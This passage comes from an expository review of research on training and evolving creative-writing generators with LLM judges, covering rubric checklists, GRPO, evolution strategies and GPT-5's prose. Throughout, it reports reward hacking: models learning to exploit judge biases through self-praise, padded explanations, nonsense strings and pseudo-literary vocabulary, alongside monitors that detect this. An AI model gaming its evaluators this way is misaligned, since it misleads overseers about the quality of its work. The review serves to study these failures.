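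This precaution may not be enough when the new score also guides the search. The offline judge's scores had no effect on the essays, so nothing pushed the author to exploit its errors. QDAIF's judge also scored each text on its own, but the search selected for high scores over thousands of iterations and found texts that merely praised a story. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares optimisation through weights, selection and revised prompts, and shows in a small worked example that the behaviour each method favours depends on where the scoring defect lies. A judge that works well in one kind of loop may therefore fail in another.

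### Later studies of the same problem

Later studies reproduce parts of this experiment, but the closest one on stories lacks systematic human grades. Valdivia and Burelli (2026), in *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models*, built a revision loop for a board game in which children aged three to six choose the elements of a story. Gemma 2, a small model with two billion parameters, wrote the stories, and five models, including Gemma 2, served as editors. Their rubric covered the protagonist, setting, mood, important object, activity and a surprise appearance, and whether each matched the request.

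Average scores rose over five rounds for every editor, from 65–79% to 86–91%. The final score was highest when the same model wrote and edited the stories. From the second round on, the editor also saw the earlier story and its own critique, and had to judge whether the new version was an improvement. Pan and colleagues found the most inflation under similar conditions, when author and judge shared a history. Two professional writers and a designer of the game reviewed the results and thought the revisions were more coherent and kept closer to the children's choices. Valdivia and Burelli call this check modest. The size of the real improvement is still unknown, and they plan to compare the scores with educators' assessments.

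In mathematics, a judge's verdicts can be checked against the correct answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) rewarded a model according to its own verdicts on school-level problems. In three of five runs, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 24%. In two of those three runs, a judge from another model family also accepted more of the wrong answers, up from 35% to more than 60%, so using a different model as judge does not reliably prevent this. The effect almost disappeared when a verifier solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer, but a story has no correct answer to work out.

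Similar behaviour appears when a program evolves prompts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes such a program, which learned to fill explanations with terms that raised the judge's scores.

### From one grade to a list of requirements

One possible remedy is to replace the overall grade with a checklist, as Zhao and colleagues do in MADE (Multi-Agent Decomposed Evolution). Language models play its three roles: a decomposer writes the list of requirements, a creator writes the candidates and a judge marks them.

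The creator starts with four candidates. For each one, the judge marks the k requirements as met (1) or unmet (0) and writes comments on what to fix. If v₁ to vₖ are these marks, then

fitness = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ) / k

A candidate that meets six of eight requirements scores 0.75. The two best candidates become parents, and the best also goes into the next round unchanged. The creator revises the parents using the judge's comments until there are four candidates again. The search stops after three rounds, or earlier if a candidate meets every requirement. Unlike the essay loop, MADE can discard a bad revision.

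Zhao and colleagues used a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, as the creator and the stronger GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows the main results.

| Test | Measure | Before evolution | After evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DevAI (software development) | Requirements met | 48.5% | 61.9% |
| DevAI | Tasks fully solved | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| InfoBench, hard set (following instructions) | Responses meeting every requirement | 72% | 95% |
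| BigGen (reasoning and other abilities) | Average score, 1–5 | 4.28 | 4.90 |
| MatPlotBench (charts) | Average score, 0–100 | 46.2 | 59.9 |

The headline result for DevAI is a rise from 39.9% to 61.9% of requirements met, but the lower figure is the score of a rival system, GPT-Pilot. MADE's first batch of candidates already met 48.5%, so evolution added 13.4 percentage points. The number of tasks that MADE solved completely fell from two to one, out of 55. That drop is too small to mean much by itself, but it illustrates a weakness of the formula: the score rises when more requirements are met, even if the result as a whole still fails.

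The improvement on InfoBench is large, and the responses did not get longer, so padding does not explain it. The BigGen and MatPlotBench results are weaker evidence because the same judge guided the search and gave the final scores. On charts, removing the judge's written comments lowered the final score from 59.9 to 54.3, so much of the improvement came from the comments rather than from selection by score.

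Zhao and colleagues also found that the judge's repeated scores agreed closely even when they made its output more random or added noise to the charts. As with GPT-4's ratings of poems, this consistency does not mean the scores were right.

A model judge does not necessarily agree more with people when it answers specific questions instead of giving an overall score. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested this on InfoBench with GPT-4o, the model that MADE used as its judge. Human experts had given each of 250 responses an overall score and a yes-or-no answer for each requirement. Agreement between the model and the experts, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.54 for overall scores and 0.46 for the yes-or-no questions when the model answered them separately. When it answered them all at once, agreement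 was only 0.17, and its answers leaned heavily towards "yes". MADE also gives its judge the whole list of questions at once.

Results for student essays were mixed. Scores on separate items sometimes matched human graders better than an overall score did, especially when the overall rubric was complicated.

### What a checklist leaves out of a story

MADE's results show that a program can evolve texts towards requirements that a judge can check, but none of its tests measured how much people enjoyed a piece of fiction. How much this helps with fiction depends on how much of a story's quality can be stated as such requirements.

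Suppose the brief is: "Write a story of at most 800 words, in the present tense and without dialogue, about a woman who returns a library book forty years late. Let the reader work out why she kept it." A decomposer might produce the requirements below, though perhaps not the last one.

| Requirement | How to check it | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| At most 800 words | Count the words | Whether the story is too long for its material |
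| Present tense, no dialogue | Look for exceptions | Whether the narration has a convincing voice |
| She returns the book forty years late | Find the event | Whether the reader cares |
| The story never states her reason | Look for a statement | Whether the writer simply forgot to give her one |
| The reader can work out her reason | Ask the judge to name it | Whether the text supports the judge's answer |
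| Her reason makes the return moving | No clear test | Most of what makes the story good |

A current model would probably meet the simple requirements in almost every draft. If the checklist contained only these, all four candidates would score 1.0 and the search would stop, even if one story were much better than the others. Adding a requirement such as "the ending is moving" would give the search something to select for, but it would bring back the vague overall judgment that the checklist was meant to replace. It would also count no more than the ban on dialogue, because the formula weights every requirement equally.

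The parts of a story also depend on one another. Without dialogue, the woman cannot explain herself to the librarian, so her actions have to show her reason. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) argues that scoring such qualities separately and adding up the scores wrongly treats them as independent. It reports that its team tried an elaborate tree of criteria, which failed, but this is evidence from experience, not a controlled comparison. A survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), cites a supporting finding from tasks where completeness matters. On these tasks, judges that consider the whole answer with a detailed rubric can do better than judges that check one item at a time, because separate checks make large omissions harder to notice.

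The list may also be poor. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) cites a benchmark on which rubrics written by models did substantially worse than those written by people. If the decomposer leaves the most important quality off the list, even a perfect judge cannot reward it.

Some evidence supports using rubrics for creative writing. In *R2-Write* (2026), three experts reviewed rubric-based evaluations by three language models and agreed with 89% of those on creative writing. But the experts saw each model's score and reasoning before deciding whether to agree. Accepting a plausible verdict is easier than reaching it independently, so this figure probably overstates how often the models and experts would agree if they worked separately.

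### Whether a checklist can be exploited

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how training responds to a known flaw in a rubric judge. One judge scored each answer against its rubric, giving a "clean" score. Another looked for an irrelevant feature and added a bonus when it found one:

reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

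Here b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. The feature was certain words, a friendly closing phrase, praise of the answer itself, or a particular layout. Wang and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters. Unlike the loops above, this training changed the generator's weights. They tested each feature on instruction following and on health questions, making eight runs in all.

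In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and the reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. In the other two, the model probably produced the feature too rarely for the bonus to reinforce it. Exploitation started between steps 68 and 478 of training, generally sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. If the same holds for fiction, a search would quickly find a judge's bias toward something like vivid imagery, which good stories often have anyway.

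The damage extended to other tasks. On WritingBench, a writing test also scored by a model, the untrained model got 4.5. Training on health questions without a planted flaw lowered this to 4.1, and training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 3.3. On Arena-Hard, a general test, some of the models that had exploited a flaw lost little or nothing. Wang and colleagues suspect that the LLM judge in that test rewarded the same habits.

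They also tested ways to detect when the exploitation began, using only training records. Monitors that examined samples from one training step at a time missed it in three of the six runs. An agent that compared early and late answers detected it in all six. A single story that ends with a neat moral may look fine, and the problem becomes obvious only when a reader sees that every late story ends that way.

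The planted bonus was large, so this experiment does not show how often ordinary rubrics have flaws that a model can exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found exploitation without a planted flaw. The researchers trained a model on medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong judge marking which rubric requirements each answer met. Three leading models from different companies then checked the marks. With the weak judge, the share of newly credited medical requirements that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

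Both judges wrongly gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, left something unstated that the judge could infer, or covered the general topic but not the specific point. Inferring unstated content would be a particular problem for the library story, because a judge might invent a plausible reason for keeping the book and give the writer credit for it.

Answers can also earn credit by claiming to be correct. *OPD Before RL* (2026) regraded such answers with a judge told not to reward these claims and to quote supporting text for each content requirement, and the scores fell. A quotation could confirm that the woman returns the book, but it would be less useful for deciding whether her reason is moving, since that depends on the whole story.

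A better judge did not solve the problem when the rubric was incomplete. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment with the strong judge, the three leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less concise, relevant and accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% covered errors or things to avoid. A story rubric could easily have the same imbalance, because it is simpler to ask for a twist or a sensory detail than to list every way a story can become tedious. All the verdicts in this comparison came from models, so it does not show which answers human readers would have preferred.

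## Training a story generator's weights on a judge's reward

The experiments with rubrics changed a model's weights, but they used medical, scientific and general questions, and only models graded the results. Other researchers have trained generators of short stories, greetings and jokes on a judge's scores, all with the same kind of reinforcement learning. Their human checks ranged from one person's opinion to a panel of 22 raters. Evolution strategies are another way to change the weights, and their proponents report that this method is less prone to reward hacking.

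### Rewarding each text relative to its group

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the generator writes several texts for the same prompt and the judge scores each one. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the method in 2024, and it has become a standard way to train language models. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, describe the calculation. If a text's reward is Rᵢ, its "advantage" is

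Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes texts with a positive advantage more probable and texts with a negative advantage less probable. The method limits how much any one batch of scores can change these probabilities. Many versions also penalize drift from the original model.

If the judge gives four stories 87, 87, 87 and 88 out of 100, the advantages are about −0.58 for the first three and 1.73 for the last. Scores of 20, 20, 20 and 90 would produce the same advantages, so a one-point difference can count as much as a 70-point one. This matters for fiction because judges' scores for stories tend to cluster, as they did in *StorySpark*.

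Random one-point differences mostly cancel out over thousands of groups, but a consistent preference does not. If the judge adds a point for every striking metaphor and otherwise rates the stories equally, the story with the metaphor gets the highest score in group after group. A judge that scores every story five points too high does no harm, because the group mean also rises by five.

### Moving towards random changes that scored well

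Evolution strategies (ES) add random noise to the weights, which produces many slightly different copies of the generator. Each copy writes some texts, the judge scores them, and the generator's weights move towards those of the copies that scored well. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, were the first to do this with all the weights of models that have billions of parameters. Their update is

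θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + α × (1/N) × (R₁ε₁ + R₂ε₂ + … + R_Nε_N)

Here θ is the full list of weights, N is the number of copies and εₙ is the random noise for copy n, whose weights are θₜ₋₁ + σεₙ. Rₙ is that copy's reward, standardised so that the rewards in each step have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The constant σ sets the size of the noise, and α sets the size of the step.

With two copies of the model, one weight might receive noise of +0.4 in the copy that scores better and −1.0 in the copy that scores worse. Their standardised rewards are +1 and −1, so multiplying each noise value by its reward and adding the results gives 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4. The average over the two copies is 0.7, so the weight rises by 0.7α, where α is the learning rate. The same calculation applies to every weight at once. Most of the change in any one weight is due to chance, but changes that help tend to add up over many steps.

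Qiu and colleagues used only 30 copies of the model, although earlier work on much smaller networks had used 10,000 or more. The method saves a lot of memory because it doesn't calculate how each weight contributed to the result, but the judge must still score many stories. If each of 30 copies writes 20 stories, the judge scores 600 stories for one step and 180,000 for 300 steps.

A GRPO step compares texts, while an ES step compares copies of the generator with small random changes to their weights. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes the goal of ES as maximizing the average reward over all such copies, not just the reward of the generator itself. Qiu and colleagues rely on this average in their main explanation of why ES should hack rewards less.

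### Stories rewarded for their structure

*Retell, Reward, Repeat* (Liu, Muston and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train three models with seven or eight billion parameters to rewrite the endings of five-sentence stories. Each story has one event replaced, and the new ending has to fit the change. For example, a story in which Kimmy and her classmates land in Paris and visit museums is changed so that their plane crashes and everyone on board dies.

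The reward came from the literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov, who described a narrative as a sequence of up to five stages. There is an equilibrium, something disrupts it, someone recognises the disruption, someone tries to repair it, and a new equilibrium follows. If a text contains s of these stages, then

narrativity = the smaller of s + 1 and 5

A text without a disruption scores 1. Four stages are enough for full marks, so that a story can begin in the middle of the action or end on a cliffhanger. Narrativity measures how fully a text is a story, regardless of its quality. To measure quality, Liu and colleagues separately rated from 1 to 3 whether the text is free of contradictions, connects its events, and keeps the key stages of the original. The lowest of the three ratings is the overall rating, since one serious failure can ruin such a short story.

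Three of the co-authors rated 200 retellings without knowing which ones people had written. The average correlation between one annotator and the median of the other two was 0.40. Liu and colleagues then compared three LLM judges with the median of all three annotators. The correlation was 0.44 for Gemini 3 Flash and lower for two smaller open models built for evaluation, M-Prometheus (0.30) and Selene-1-mini (0.25). Gemini's figure doesn't quite show that it matched a human annotator, because the median of three people's ratings is less noisy than the median of two. Selene's figure should be 0.22, the average of its four published correlations. Liu and colleagues seem to have counted one of them, −0.05 for logic, as positive.

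The two weaker judges provided the training rewards. Selene scored narrativity in one set of runs, and Prometheus scored overall quality in another. Gemini only evaluated the finished models, so training could not exploit its particular weaknesses. The generator wrote 16 endings for each prompt, and training stopped once the average reward had stayed within 0.1 of the maximum for 200 steps. The table shows Gemini's overall ratings on a test set of 1,871 stories. Human-written endings averaged 2.81.

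| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuned on human endings | Trained on Prometheus's overall score | Trained on Selene's narrativity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.08 | 2.26 | 2.40 | 2.55 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.94 | 2.32 | 2.02 | 2.52 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2.22 | 2.21 | 2.33 | 2.43 |

Every model improved under both rewards, with the largest gains under the narrativity reward. A judge that agrees only weakly with people can therefore still be useful for training, at least by Gemini's assessment, probably because many of the judge's errors cancel out.

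The narrativity scores look less encouraging. Gemini gave the trained Qwen and Olmo models 4.89 and 4.90, higher than the 4.72 it gave the human endings, although it rated both models well below people for overall quality. The models had learned to include more of Todorov's stages than human writers do.

Training on narrativity can produce endings that contradict the story. In one story, a plane crash has killed everyone, so nobody is left to recognise the problem or try to fix it. The Llama and Qwen models trained on narrativity both got around this by letting one character, Kimmy, survive. Gemini gave both endings full marks for narrativity and the lowest mark for logic. The paper's main text attributes a more sensible ending, about the wreckage, to the Llama model trained on narrativity, but the appendix attributes it to the Llama model trained on Prometheus's score.

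Gemini also missed a contradiction in another story, in which Max and May are at a tavern and don't play darts because they are not competitive. The trained Qwen model had them play chess instead and wrote, "Max won, but May vowed to train. They vowed to rematch." Gemini gave this full marks on everything, including logic.

The only human check of the trained models was a blind comparison of 50 pairs of endings by a fourth co-author, who had not rated the earlier stories. This annotator preferred the Llama model trained on narrativity to the one fine-tuned on human endings 72% of the time. With only 50 pairs, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. The fine-tuned model was also a weak baseline, because it often copied the original ending, sending Kimmy to the museums after the crash. No human compared the trained models with the untrained ones,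 so the only evidence that training improved them comes from Gemini.

### The same judge with a different question

Liu and colleagues also tried other combinations of judge and question on the Llama model. The table again shows Gemini's ratings. "Complete" means the retelling keeps the key stages of the original, and "overall" is the average of each story's lowest rating.

| Training reward | Logical | Complete | Overall |
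|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 2.74 | 2.53 | 2.08 |
| Selene, narrativity | 2.79 | 2.74 | 2.55 |
| Selene, overall quality | 1.82 | 2.78 | 1.76 |
| Prometheus, narrativity | 2.66 | 2.25 | 2.06 |
| Prometheus, overall quality, 3-point scale | 2.80 | 2.59 | 2.40 |
| Prometheus, overall quality, 5-point scale | 2.92 | 2.06 | 2.02 |

Training on Selene's scores produced both the best model and the worst. Selene's narrativity scores correlated with the annotators' ratings at 0.39, but its logic scores did not correlate with theirs. The model trained on Selene's score for overall quality, which includes logic, became much less logical than before training. If Gemini's ratings are right, this is reward hacking even by Laidlaw and colleagues' strict definition, since quality fell below its starting level.

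The Prometheus results are harder to explain. Changing the scale from three points to five raised the logic rating above that of the human endings. But the model dropped so many parts of the original stories that its overall rating fell slightly below that of the untrained model. Training on Prometheus's narrativity score lowered Gemini's narrativity rating from 4.35 to 4.22. A judge's average correlation with people would not have predicted these differences. But each row appears to be a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

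### Greetings that people also rated highly

*Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) used far more human raters. The study trained a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters to write Chinese greetings for common occasions, such as New Year, and less common ones, such as buying a car.

The judge scored a good greeting 1 and a bad one 0. Wei and colleagues refined its prompt by having one model write bad greetings meant to pass as good while a second model tried to catch them. When a bad greeting passed, the second model received feedback and revised its criteria. When one was caught, the first model had to find a subtler kind of flaw. The second model also judged real greetings with known labels and revised its criteria after mistakes, so that it didn't learn to catch only the first model's greetings. Its final criteria became the judge's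 prompt for GRPO.

The rival reward came from a reward model trained on 7,896 pairs of greetings that a team of LLM agents had compared. One agent listed a greeting's merits, another listed its faults, a third weighed them and a fourth checked the reasoning. For a greeting that wished someone an operation as gentle as a spring breeze, the agent looking for merits praised the metaphor, while the agent looking for faults objected that it made light of surgery. This team also served as a second automatic evaluator of the finished models.

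The table shows the share of greetings each evaluator considered good before and after training with the refined judge. Only the last column contains human evaluations.

| Occasions | Stage | Judge that gave the reward | Team of LLM agents | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Before | 56.0% | 59.2% | 57.6% |
| Common | After | 96.6% | 92.4% | 95.0% |
| Less common | Before | 52.8% | 47.6% | 53.8% |
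| Less common | After | 93.4% | 91.0% | 92.4% |

For common occasions, the judge's rate rose by 40.6 percentage points and the human rate by 37.4, a proxy gap of 3.2 points. For less common occasions, the gap was 2.0 points. This is good evidence that a judge's reward can improve creative writing in ways that people notice.

The human raters were 22 native Chinese speakers, all employees or interns who worked separately from the research team. They scored each greeting from 1 to 3 on language, creativity, emotion, cultural fit and content, and a greeting counted as good if its weighted average was at least 2. That threshold is fairly low, and a rate of good greetings near 95% leaves little room to detect further differences. However, the underlying scores also rose; creativity, for example, went from 1.96 to 2.65. The published protocol does not mention hiding from the raters which model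 wrote each greeting.

On a test set of 2,000 real greetings, half popular with users and half not, the judge accepted 98% of the popular ones but also about 27% of the unpopular ones. The generator could have learned to exploit this leniency, but the human ratings show little sign that it did. The contest may have removed the judge's most easily exploited weaknesses, but Wei and colleagues did not test this by training a generator with an unrefined judge.

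Training with the reward model failed to converge unless the generator first learned from example greetings. After the generator had learned from them, human raters considered 94.6% of its greetings for common occasions good, and 91.2% of those for less common ones. The refined judge's lead of 0.4 and 1.2 points could easily be chance, because all the rates are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests samples of about 500 greetings. Learning from examples alone had already reached 90.0% and 86.2%, so much of the improvement over the untrained model did not require a judge.

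A greeting is also easier to write than a story. It is short and positive and often relies on set phrases, so a model can improve a lot by learning what is customary. Wei and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for long fiction.

### GPT-4.1's favourite joke

A 2025 experiment posted on the forum LessWrong used a much simpler judge. In *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1*, Qwen3-8B wrote jokes, GPT-4.1 scored them, and GRPO updated Qwen's weights. At first, GPT-4.1 only rated how funny each joke was, from 1 to 5. Training on this score led Qwen to repeat well-known jokes.

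A more detailed rubric then rewarded originality as well. The reward rose, and Qwen learned to write absurd jokes, often with a "bonus joke" at the end. GPT-4.1 gave one of these jokes, involving a tiny alien spaceship, 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality. The experimenter disagreed with these scores and did not find the highest-scoring joke funny either.

In the next version, GPT-4.1 scored only humour but was told to consider originality. The reward climbed again, and two jokes, one about a timeshare in hell, tied for first place with 9 out of 10. The experimenter worried that GPT-4.1 favoured jokes about people being swindled by the devil, so they went back to an earlier checkpoint of Qwen and trained it again. The new winner was another absurd joke, although Qwen's instructions had not called for absurdity. The experimenter concluded that Qwen had simply learned to write jokes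 that GPT-4.1 scored highly.

This is one person's opinion, without blind ratings or a comparison with jokes from before training. It shows that the reward can rise while at least one reader finds the jokes poor, but it doesn't measure the proxy gap.

Comments on the post suggest that the wording of the judge's prompt was part of the problem. One reader asked Claude to rate the winning joke and got 6 out of 10. After the reader explained that there would be many jokes, some good and some bad, and asked for complete honesty, Claude gave it a 3 and sensibly criticized its disjointed plot. Another reader got the same criticism from Claude but a score of 7.

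Another comment describes an attempt to produce the least funny joke possible. The model phi-4-reasoning wrote a question about a coffee bean at a prom, followed by a long string of meaningless characters. It added an explanation that the joke was predictable, overused and universally regarded as unfunny. OpenAI's o4-mini gave it 10 out of 10 for unfunniness. The explanation is unrelated to the joke and resembles the texts in QDAIF that praised a story instead of telling one.

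### The claim that evolution hacks rewards less

All of these experiments used GRPO. Qiu and colleagues argue that ES would be safer, and the abstract of *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (ICML 2026) lists "reduced susceptibility to reward hacking" among the advantages of ES. Their evidence is a test in which they trained Qwen-2.5-7B to answer questions more concisely. The reward measured only conciseness, so a short wrong answer could score as well as a short correct one.

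Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsensical symbols when there was little or no penalty for drifting from the original model. Stronger penalties prevented this. Models trained with ES never produced such strings, although ES had no penalty and reached similar or higher rewards. The results of ES also varied much less across the four runs of each setting.

The other measure was KL divergence, which is how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. If p is the probability of a text under the trained model and q its probability under the original, the divergence is the average of log(p/q) over texts the trained model writes. The table compares settings with no penalty and settings with the penalty that gave GRPO its highest reward.

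| Method | Conciseness reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.867 | 0.86 |
| GRPO, best penalty setting | 0.911 | 1.59 |
| ES, smaller steps | 0.889 | 0.27 |
| ES, larger steps | 0.919 | 0.81 |

ES did better on both measures, but the averages exclude the models that hacked the reward, so they don't show how often hacking happened or how far those models drifted.

A low KL divergence would not rule out hacking either. Wahi points out that a small change can be enough if the behaviour that exploits the judge is already common. Suppose a generator ends half its stories with a neat moral, and training makes it do so every time without changing anything else. Readers would notice the difference after a few stories, but the KL divergence would be only log 2, or about 0.69, because the new model is just twice as likely to write any given story with a moral.

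Qiu and colleagues offer two main reasons for the result. First, GRPO samples every word, so the model may by chance produce a single symbol that earns a high reward, which training then reinforces. In ES, each copy of the model always chooses its most probable next word, so all the variation comes from the weights. Second, ES optimises the average reward of many slightly different copies, so it tends to move away from an exploit that works only with very particular weights, because most of the copies around it score badly. They say that their broader account of why the two methods behave so differently still needs direct evidence.

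*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) casts some doubt on the argument about averages. Earlier work on small networks concluded that ES estimates a gradient, the direction in which the average reward rises fastest, and therefore favours robust solutions. Its experiments suggest that with large language models, ES instead finds individual random changes that improve the model and moves towards them. If so, findings about robustness in small networks may not apply to large language models.

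Even if the argument about averages is right, averaging may not help much with fiction. A meaningless symbol that happens to earn a high reward is a narrow exploit, and a slight change to the weights could easily make the model stop producing it. But many nearby versions of a generator would write somewhat more ornately, and a judge that favors ornate prose would reward them all, so averaging over these copies would not remove the judge's bias.

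### Side effects of random changes

Later comparisons found that ES can cause other damage, though they did not test reward hacking. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. ES came close to GRPO on most mathematics and reasoning tasks. However, as ES trained one model on an arithmetic game, the model's accuracy on an unrelated test of everyday reasoning fell by about 10% from its peak. The decline continued after its score on the game stopped improving. With GRPO, accuracy on the unrelated test stayed stable.

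Hoy and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on four tasks in turn. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and rose slightly with GRPO, although ES did better on a test of following instructions. After the first task, ES had drifted less than GRPO on that task, as measured by KL divergence, in line with Qiu and colleagues' finding. But training on mathematics then shifted the model's answers about chemistry by 0.62 with ES and only 0.01 with GRPO. Results varied widely between runs, and Hoy and colleagues concluded that ES does not always have lower KL divergence than GRPO.

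Their explanation follows from the update formula. In directions that don't affect the reward, the rewards have no connection with the noise, so each step moves a weight at random, with a variance of α²/N. Over T steps and d weights, the expected squared distance from the starting point is

distance² ≈ α² × d × T / N

With α = 0.00075, four billion weights, 100 steps and 30 copies, random drift alone would move the weights a distance of about 87. The measured distance after the first task was 87.28 under ES and 1.00 under GRPO, so almost all the movement under ES was random drift.

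This could be a problem for a story generator even if the judge is hard to exploit. If the judge scores plot and coherence but not voice, random changes could gradually damage the voice without lowering the score. Human raters would see quality fall while the judge's score held steady or rose. Reward hacking produces the same pattern, but here the cause would be random changes. Larger populations or fewer steps might reduce the drift.

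No published study appears to have used an LLM judge to evolve a story generator's weights and also collected blind human ratings of the stories from each generation. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) comes closest in some respects. An LLM judge compares the model's answer with an opponent's, and the model gets a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. However, the weights are updated with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, rather than an evolutionary algorithm, and the model does not write stories.

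## GPT-5's fiction and the test with pseudo-literary nonsense

Outsiders usually see only the finished text from a commercial model and have to guess how the company trained it. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, argued that its fiction was full of images that sound literary but make no sense. He thought this happened because OpenAI had optimised the model for high scores from other language models, at the expense of human readers.

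Readers can check whether GPT-5 writes this kind of prose by reading its stories, and Heilig has tested whether GPT models overrate it. The claim that an LLM judge's reward caused the style is an inference, and other explanations also fit the facts.

### What readers noticed

OpenAI presented GPT-5 as a much better writer than its predecessors. At the launch, the company promised "compelling, resonant writing with literary depth and rhythm" (Fortune, 2025).

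In one GPT-5 story, a machine speaks through a loudspeaker on a desk and offers to "adjust" the narrator's brother so that he will suffer less. The narrator objects, and feels "like an insect yelling at a microscope". The image conveys how small and helpless the narrator is, but a microscope doesn't listen or decide anything, and the machine does both. A generous reader could reply that the image works because the narrator feels that arguing is useless. Many of the disputed images are like this one, slightly wrong rather than meaningless, so readers can disagree about how many of them are faulty.

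The person who prompted this story thought some of GPT-5's sentences were excellent, but found slightly-off similes much more common. *GPT-5 has a temperature issue*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, complains of "light nonsense" in the model's fiction but describes some of its plot decisions as interesting. These are individual impressions and don't measure how often incoherent images appear.

*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) measured some related habits by comparing text from leading models with paraphrases. The models overused rare word sequences, inanimate subjects, nouns turned into verbs, and clauses that omit "that", such as "the story the model wrote". Earlier research had found that such constructions take more effort to read. The overuse was less pronounced in essays than in conversations, and it varied between models. The study did not cover fiction, and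 a sentence with all these features can still make sense. But the results suggest that the strangeness readers complain about is partly measurable and not confined to GPT-5.

### Rating a text as it turns into nonsense

The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, describes how Heilig tested GPT models as judges. Heilig started with a deliberately plain text of three short sentences, in which a man walks along a street and notices a surveillance camera. The middle sentence is "It was raining." Heilig then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. The models rated the literary quality of each version out of 10.

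The most extreme versions were close to pure nonsense. One begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash" and ends with "Photons whispering prayers". The first word is the title of a Wagner opera about the end of the gods. A cryptographic hash is a short code a program calculates from a file, so nothing can bleed through it. The man, the street and the rain have disappeared, leaving words that often turn up in ambitious writing, with no event to connect them.

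The GPT models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with their "reasoning" features switched on, which let a model work through a problem before answering. Heilig also added nonsense to arguments and asked the models to evaluate them, and this could shift their verdicts in either direction.

Heilig tested OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the newest at the time, but not the later GPT-5.5. AFP mentions no other developers' models in the 2026 experiment, although Anthropic's Claude had also praised some of GPT-5's prose as literature in 2025. Heilig repeated the tests many times, but AFP gives neither the number of trials nor the average scores, so the size of the effect is unclear.

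AFP's report contains no statement from OpenAI. After Heilig published details of a similar experiment in August 2025, GPT began to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", which he took as a sign that someone at OpenAI had modified the model to recognise them. The model could also have learned to recognise the phrases if discussions of his work entered its training data. In either case, the published phrases are now less useful for testing newer models, and a repeat of the experiment would need new ones.

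### How far the ratings show an error

A high score for the Wagner sentence is hard to defend. The milder versions are harder to assess, because the starting text is so flat that some additions would improve it. "Rain ticked on the camera's housing" is more atmospheric than "It was raining" and still makes sense, so a judge that gives it a higher score may be right. The error begins where the judge's scores keep rising after readers' ratings have stopped. To find that point, people would have to rate the same versions without knowing the judge's scores, and AFP reports no such ratings.

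Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in the research, told AFP that it was "not clear" that human beings are very different, since almost all forms of intelligence have blind spots. This is a fair objection to treating the result as peculiar to machines, but it doesn't make the judge any safer to use. Shevlin also thought the effect could leave processes with little human oversight "ripe for exploitation", such as academic journals' use of language models to review submissions. An evolutionary search also has little human oversight, since it may make thousands of selections before anyone reads a story.

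*What is Good?* (2026) suggests that impressive vocabulary is not the main reason a language model gives a literary passage a high score. Researchers weakened one feature of the passages at a time and had a language model score the results. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the score by only 0.41 points on average, while damaging the structure lowered it by 2.8 and damaging the voice by 2.3.

The results may differ because the two experiments changed texts in opposite directions. A good passage put into simpler words keeps its structure and voice, so the judge can still score it highly. Heilig's plain text had few literary qualities, and the added words may have supplied signs of a literary voice. This doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because the Wagner sentence also lacks the structure that seemed to raise the other judge's scores. The same study found that the model's stated reasons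 did not always match its scoring, so changing a sentence and scoring it again is a better test than asking the judge to explain its score.

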